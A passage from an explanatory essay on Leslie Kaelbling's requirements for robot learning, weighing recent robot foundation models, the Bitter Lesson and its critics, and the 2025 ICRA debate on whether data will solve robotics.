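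On longer simulated tasks with 12 demonstrations each, APPL succeeded 50% of the time after the researchers moved the objects, against 10% for a single policy trained on the whole task. The two methods differed in several ways, including APPL's division of the task into skills and its use of an agent to choose among them. When Jiang and colleagues kept the same policies but hid the policies' descriptions from that agent, success fell substantially, so part of the advantage came from information about when each policy applied. The language model also did design work that Kaelbling expected human engineers to do, so a robot may need built-in structure without people having to write all of it.

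### Current robots and the essay's four requirements

Large pretrained models have improved most in sample efficiency since the essay. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports tests on ten short tasks, such as opening jars and pulling zips. After one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, and with no further training, the model succeeded 59% of the time. Ten small updates to its weights, using five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations), raised this to 83%.

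Kaelbling's household robot would need to learn from about as few examples as GEN-1.5 did, and fail less often. GEN-1.5 first needed more than eight months of pretraining, but Kaelbling's demand for sample efficiency applies mainly after the robot is delivered. She looked to meta-learning to produce robots that learn quickly once deployed. Generalist trained GEN-1.5 without an explicit meta-learning procedure and says the ability to learn quickly emerged from ordinary pretraining.

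The models also generalize better than the deep RL systems of 2020. The robotics company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 in homes that were not in the training data. The robot could clean kitchens and bedrooms, though it did not always succeed on the first try. *π0.7* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes a later model that can follow instructions for kitchen appliances in unfamiliar places and make a robot fold laundry without training examples of that robot doing it. Generalist taught GEN-1.5 to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush. When given a banana instead, it swept with the banana, and when given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. With so much training data, it is hard to be sure that any behaviour is new, but Generalist searched nearly 1.9 million recorded scenes for similar actions and found nothing very close to what the robot did with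 the dustpan.

The evidence that these models are compositional is weaker. Physical Intelligence calls π0.7's results "the first signs of compositional generalization". After separate demonstrations of unzipping a pouch and taking money out of it, GEN-1.5 did the two tasks in sequence, supplying the movements in between. But *Scale Up Strategically* (Qi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that six robot foundation models often failed to combine the parts of an instruction correctly.

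Qi and colleagues trained each model on examples in which two features always went together, such as one colour with one kind of object. They then tested it on new combinations to see which feature it followed. In one test, they asked for a blue cup when the scene held only a blue star and a red cup. In runs where π0.5 clearly followed either colour or object type, it followed colour about 79% of the time. Most of the models relied heavily on colour and much less on size or the verb in the instruction. A household robot with this habit might pick up a blue cup when asked to push it.

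The same researchers used this ranking to decide which examples to collect. In simulated tests that varied all the features, 400 demonstrations chosen this way worked better than 800 chosen by standard methods. When only verbs and sizes varied, however, π0.5 succeeded 51% of the time with examples chosen by the ranking, against 68% with random selection. APPL, which has separate skills to combine, solved only 8 of 16 new combinations in simulation. The ability to recombine skills is clearest in the planning robots, whose designers built it in, but their plans work only if their models describe each skill accurately enough.

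Incremental learning has the least evidence behind it. GEN-1.5 can use a demonstration without training, but only while the demonstration stays in its 30-second memory. Fine-tuning can store a skill for longer, but Generalist's tests measured adaptation to individual tasks, not whether one model could keep adding skills for years. Physical Intelligence has addressed parts of the problem, with a method released in November 2025 for improving a robot's policy through the robot's own experience and a memory system added in March 2026 for tasks longer than ten minutes. Kaelbling's modular robots can add a rule for pouring without changing the rule for pushing, which should prevent one kind of forgetting, but the demonstrations involve only a few skills, not a lifetime of housework.

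### The missing comparison

No large-scale robot experiment appears to have tested a particular built-in structure by training models with and without it on the same data and compute. Generalist's comparisons show what more data can do. APPL and PDSketch test structure, but with small amounts of data, where structure should in theory help most.

Even the large models contain design choices that such an experiment could test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that π0.7 joins a 4-billion-parameter language model to a separate 860-million-parameter network that generates movements. Physical Intelligence credits its training recipe more than this architecture. Only a controlled comparison could show how much separating the two networks contributes.

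Small experiments may also lead researchers to choose the wrong design for a large model. A researcher who had stopped at 9 million photographs would have concluded that convolution was essential. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) found a similar problem in robot models that combine vision, language and action. The study tested four ready-made vision networks, ranging from a convolutional one with 5 million parameters to a transformer with 93 million. The network that worked best in a small robot model was not reliably the best in a larger one. The four networks also differed in size and pretraining, so the study could not isolate the effect of convolution.

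A better test would repeat the vision transformer experiment with robots. Researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with a built-in representation of objects in three-dimensional space and one without, on 1,000, 30,000 and 500,000 hours of the same recordings. They could measure how well each model learns new tasks in unfamiliar homes, and whether the advantage of the built-in structure shrinks with more data.

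## History and expert judgement: the bitter lesson and the replies to it

Researchers have had no large controlled experiment on robots, so they have argued from the history of AI. The best-known such argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), published 17 months before Kaelbling's essay. Sutton claimed that over 70 years, general methods that exploit more computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a wide margin.

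Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. A researcher with a fixed amount of computing can do little to improve a program except add knowledge, so most researchers do that. But if the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computing after ten years, and a method that can use the extra computing overtakes one that can't.

He gives four cases. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost a competition in the 1970s to statistical models that did more computing. In vision,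 researchers first wrote programs to look for edges or simple solid shapes, and later replaced them with networks that learn what to look for.

According to Sutton, built-in knowledge always helps at first but later holds back progress. He accepts that researchers could in principle add knowledge and use more computing together, but says that in practice work on one takes time from the other. He also argues that programs full of special knowledge become complicated in ways that make extra computing harder to use.

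Sutton would build in only search, learning and other general methods of discovery, and would leave out simple ideas about space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. Kaelbling disagrees on two of these points. In her essay she proposes building in reasoning about three-dimensional space, and in a 2025 chapter she and Lozano-Pérez add objects. But she also proposes forward search with a learned model, which combines the two methods Sutton most recommends. Meta-learning also fits his wish for machines that can "discover like we can".

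Convolution is harder to classify as either a general method or built-in knowledge. Sutton notes that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain invariances, and he counts their success as evidence for general methods. But convolution builds in assumptions about space and symmetry, which are both on his list of things to leave out.

### Brooks's reply

About a week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity was still essential to these systems but had moved to a different part of them. People designed convolution. They also choose each network's architecture and collect and label the training images, and Brooks considers this as much a way of building in knowledge as programming it directly.

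Brooks's example of missing knowledge is a vision network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would not make this mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network had not learned to recover an object's real colour from its colour in the camera image, which changes with the light. Brooks also wanted researchers to count everything a solution uses, including human work, data and electricity. Electricity matters especially for a robot that runs on a battery. By his figures, the computers in a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs 20.

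Brooks had predicted that making a network learn that objects can appear anywhere in a picture would increase the computing required "by many orders of magnitude". Google's vision transformer, which came out soon afterwards, had to learn much of this for itself, yet with enough images it took less computing to train than a leading convolutional network. It did keep some of the structure of convolutional networks, since it applies the same weights to every patch of the picture.

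Brooks is right that people still design parts of every system, but this doesn't show that they should design more. Choosing a general-purpose network and gathering photographs is different from writing down what a stop sign looks like, and the more general approach gave better results in Sutton's four cases.

Kaelbling had been thinking about the same problem before Sutton or Brooks wrote. In a lecture that the University of Oxford (2019) recorded three weeks before Sutton's essay appeared, she remarked on how much people were arguing about the roles of learning and reasoning, and she treated the choice as a matter of engineering. She does the same in her 2020 essay, where she asks which biases help a learner without badly hampering it. As a commenter on Brooks's post noted, engineers have to encode knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, and it is not obvious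 how to do this.

### Whether the pattern extends to robots

Sutton's argument depends on the price of computing, so it is strongest where computing can replace experience. A chess or Go program is given the exact rules and can play against itself millions of times for little more than the cost of running the machines. Speech and vision researchers could use existing recordings and photographs. Nie and Wang (2026) point out in *Teach and Grow* that language models could likewise be trained on text, code, books and webpages that already existed for other reasons, but robot learning has no such ready-made collection. Cheaper computing also does not shorten the time a robot needs for a physical task such as opening a stuck drawer.

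Simulation weakens this objection for some tasks. Engineers can simulate a robot's legs and the ground well enough for the robot to practise walking on a computer. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez concede that walking is among the tasks at which learned policies substantially outperform more engineered ones, which is what one would expect from Sutton's argument. Cloth, food and cluttered cupboards are harder to simulate. For those tasks, the relevant cost is that of recording real activity, which has also been falling, as Generalist's inexpensive sensors show.

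Four cases are also a small sample, and Sutton chose them. All four have a clear measure of success, such as a won game or a correctly recognized word, which makes it easy to tell whether more computing has helped. A task like "look after this household" has no such measure. Li (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, reports a similar objection from Csaba Szepesvári, an RL theorist, who calls it a fallacy to conclude that more data and less structure always win. Szepesvári thinks the history of AI is still too short to support that rule. He concludes that nobody can predict which methods will work, so researchers should try a variety of approaches.

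The quality of the available knowledge probably matters too. In his notes, the physicist Michael Nielsen quotes an exchange between Kyle Cranmer, a particle physicist who uses machine learning, and Danilo Rezende of DeepMind. Cranmer said that some problems in lattice field theory, a way of calculating how particles interact, are almost hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable when researchers build in the symmetries. Rezende agreed and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more in fields where existing knowledge is weak.

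Protein folding was one of Rezende's examples of success through built-in knowledge, but the example has since become less clear. In 2024 DeepMind dropped the part of AlphaFold that built in rotational symmetry and trained AlphaFold 3 on randomly rotated examples instead. The new model predicted a wider range of structures than its predecessor. Even exact knowledge may therefore no longer be worth building in once a model has enough data and computing power.

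Engineers know a great deal about geometry and how rigid objects move, but much less about how a shirt crumples or where a particular family would want its post put. For a household robot, Rezende's rule would therefore mean building in the geometry and having the robot learn the rest, which is close to what Kaelbling proposes.

### How researchers have used the essay

Kaelbling's essay appears to have no published rebuttal. Sutton and Brooks wrote before it, and later disputes about data in robotics concern a broader question than the one she raised about RL. Researchers have cited the essay to explain what is wrong with deep RL or treated it as a set of goals.

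Taylor, Berrueta and Murphey (2021), in *Active Learning in Robotics*, cite Kaelbling's essay and two other works for the claim that most deep RL methods are ill-suited to robots. They say these methods need too much data, fail to generalize between tasks, and cannot learn incrementally or guarantee safety. Their list adds safety to Kaelbling's requirements and leaves out compositional learning. They also differ from her in emphasis, proposing that robots choose the movements that yield the most information and looking to control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, for ways to do this safely.

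*SAGCI-System* (2021) takes its name from Kaelbling's four requirements. The system builds a simulation of the objects in front of a robot, corrects it by having the robot touch and move the objects, and then uses it to learn new tasks. It stores each object as a file that lists the object's parts and how they connect. *SAGCI-System* argues that this hierarchical structure directly makes the robot's knowledge compositional and incremental. Such files should make knowledge easier to reuse and add to, but they are not evidence that a robot can keep adding skills for years.

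In a broad survey, Li summarizes the essay in a few lines alongside the views of Sutton, Brooks, Szepesvári and others on how to reach stronger intelligence. These citations show that other researchers found Kaelbling's requirements useful, but they provide little independent evidence that she was right, because none of the three works was designed to test her argument.

### The 2025 debate

In May 2025, at the major robotics conference ICRA in Atlanta, six roboticists debated whether data will solve robotics and automation. Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT and Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech argued that it will. Kaelbling, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University argued that it won't. But their sides were assigned, according to *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (Grassmann, 2025), an account by a robotics researcher who watched the recording. Each speaker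 began with a three-minute pitch and later moved towards a personal opinion. Grassmann places all six somewhere in the middle, so their opening pitches are a poor guide to what they believe.

Rus argued that physical models work in controlled settings but fail outside them. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Rus's group puts sensors on volunteers and records their movements, gaze and fingertip pressure as they chop vegetables and pour liquids. The group trains robots on these recordings, which include rare events that a programmer might not think of, such as an ingredient slipping.

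Tedrake cited a two-armed robot that cores and slices apples. Engineers used to program such a robot's responses to mistakes one by one. As Tedrake's group collected demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from errors without that programming. This is the most direct evidence that either side offered, although it comes from one laboratory's account of its own robot. Garg argued that data had given a divided field a common foundation, and that roboticists would need to do a lot of empirical work before returning to theory.

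On the other side, Billard said that more data helps only if it contains something new. She compared data points to books in a library, which are useless until somebody reads them and works out what they have in common. Park objected to the cost of large models and warned that a robot that handles more than 99 per cent of situations can still cause a catastrophe in the rest. MIT CSAIL quotes Kaelbling as saying that "data can show us patterns, but models give us understanding" and that safety-critical uses need more than trial and error. Grassmann attributes a very similar line about understanding to Billard.

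When an audience member asked about safety, the moderator, Ken Goldberg, recalled a demonstration in which a robot using explicit models and no learning shaved the roboticist Sami Haddadin with a razor. Goldberg jokingly suggested trying it with a learned policy the following year.

Kaelbling also warned against reasoning from language models to robots, and said that robotics would be "way harder". In Grassmann's account, she described intelligence as a combination of priors (what a system assumes before it sees data) and data, and asked how to trade them off. Grassmann's own formula for this is αP + (1 − α)D = I, where P stands for priors, D for data, I for intelligence and α for the weight on priors. The formula is misleading because it only adds priors and data together, while a good prior also makes each example more useful. In the braking problem, for example, eight examples are enough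 only for a learner that already assumes distant cars don't matter.

Even the case for data included some built-in structure. Rus said transformers are unsuitable for robots and recommended state-space models, which carry information from one moment to the next. Rus said these models also need less data and energy. Choosing a network because its form suits a robot's experience is choosing an inductive bias. An audience member made the corresponding point about simulation by asking about synthetic data, which comes from a model that somebody had to build.

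*Science Robotics* later published a write-up of the debate. Kaelbling did not co-write it, although the other five speakers did, so her 2025 chapter is a better source for her considered view.

### Where the data should come from

Supporters of large-scale learning disagree about which kinds of data are good enough. In his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*, the Berkeley roboticist Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argued that robot models need a lot of experience from real robots. He compared simulation, videos of people and recordings from hand-held grippers to a spork, which works as both a spoon and a fork but does neither job very well. He would use these sources to supplement data from real robots, not replace it.

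Levine and Kaelbling agree that a robot's own experience is hard to replace. Kaelbling concludes that robots must learn from less of it, while Levine concludes that developers must collect more. Generalist's GEN-1 later learned mostly from recordings of people. Its results are partial evidence against Levine's view, and they also weaken Kaelbling's premise that useful data come only from a robot's own actions.

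Developers can also build structure into data collection. *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel* (2026) describes a method that treats a robot's surroundings as a set of separate factors. If a task varies across ten objects, ten positions and ten kinds of lighting, covering every combination takes 1,000 scenes, but starting from one scene and changing one factor at a time takes 28. The smaller set is enough only if the robot's policy can recombine what it learned about each factor. The robot still needs compositional learning, but a person can meet part of that need by planning the demonstrations, without changing the network.

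Nishanth Kumar, a doctoral student in Kaelbling's group, set out the arguments on both sides in *Will Scaling Solve Robotics?*, an essay about discussions at a 2023 conference on robot learning. Supporters of scaling argued that it had already worked in vision and language, and that early robot models were improving. Others argued against relying on scale alone because people expect a robot to work almost every time, and small errors accumulate over a long job.

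In MIT EECS's *Helping robots practice skills independently to adapt to unfamiliar environments*, Kumar says his own team's algorithm lets a robot get meaningfully better at particular skills with tens or hundreds of data points, where standard RL needs thousands or millions. The comparison somewhat favours his method, since adapting a skill the robot already has is easier than learning one from nothing. But a robot newly delivered to a house would also be adapting skills it already has.

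### Kaelbling and pretrained models

In their 2025 chapter, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez describe how a structured robot could use large pretrained models. They treat language models as a richer but less reliable version of the hand-written knowledge bases of early AI. A robot could query a language model about where to find tea in a kitchen, which would help with Kaelbling's own test of making tea in a stranger's house. It could also request a plan, then use its world model to check the plan and repair or reject it. Vision models would pick out objects and estimate their shapes so that the robot could build a three-dimensional model of the scene.

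In the chapter, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez also repeat part of Brooks's reply to Sutton. They note that developers who minimize human design to avoid building in wrong biases still choose the network's inputs and outputs, the rewards and the training environments.

They are more tentative about which structure a robot needs. They ask whether robots need any internal representations besides language and images, and leave the question open. They commit to objects and three-dimensional space because of a "strong intuition" that a robot's representations should mirror the structure of the world. They are not strongly committed to their particular list of modules.

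In Kaelbling's 2020 terms, pretraining is learning in the factory, and the chapter discusses foundation models under that heading. When such a model learns a new task from one demonstration in somebody's home, it is learning in the wild. Her framework covers both, and much of her disagreement with the developers of these models is about how much structure engineers should provide before training starts.

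Some of the disagreement is about kind, not just degree. When a developer trains a network end to end, from camera images to movements, training determines whether the network represents objects or plans ahead. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez want engineers to ensure that a robot does both, and to keep its skills in separate modules.

Counting pretraining as factory learning also makes Kaelbling's framework harder to test. If every success of a large model is credited to factory learning, no result could count against the framework. Her claim about built-in structure is easier to prove wrong. It would be false if robots without built-in structure for objects, space and planning learned new jobs in unfamiliar homes as quickly and reliably as robots with it.
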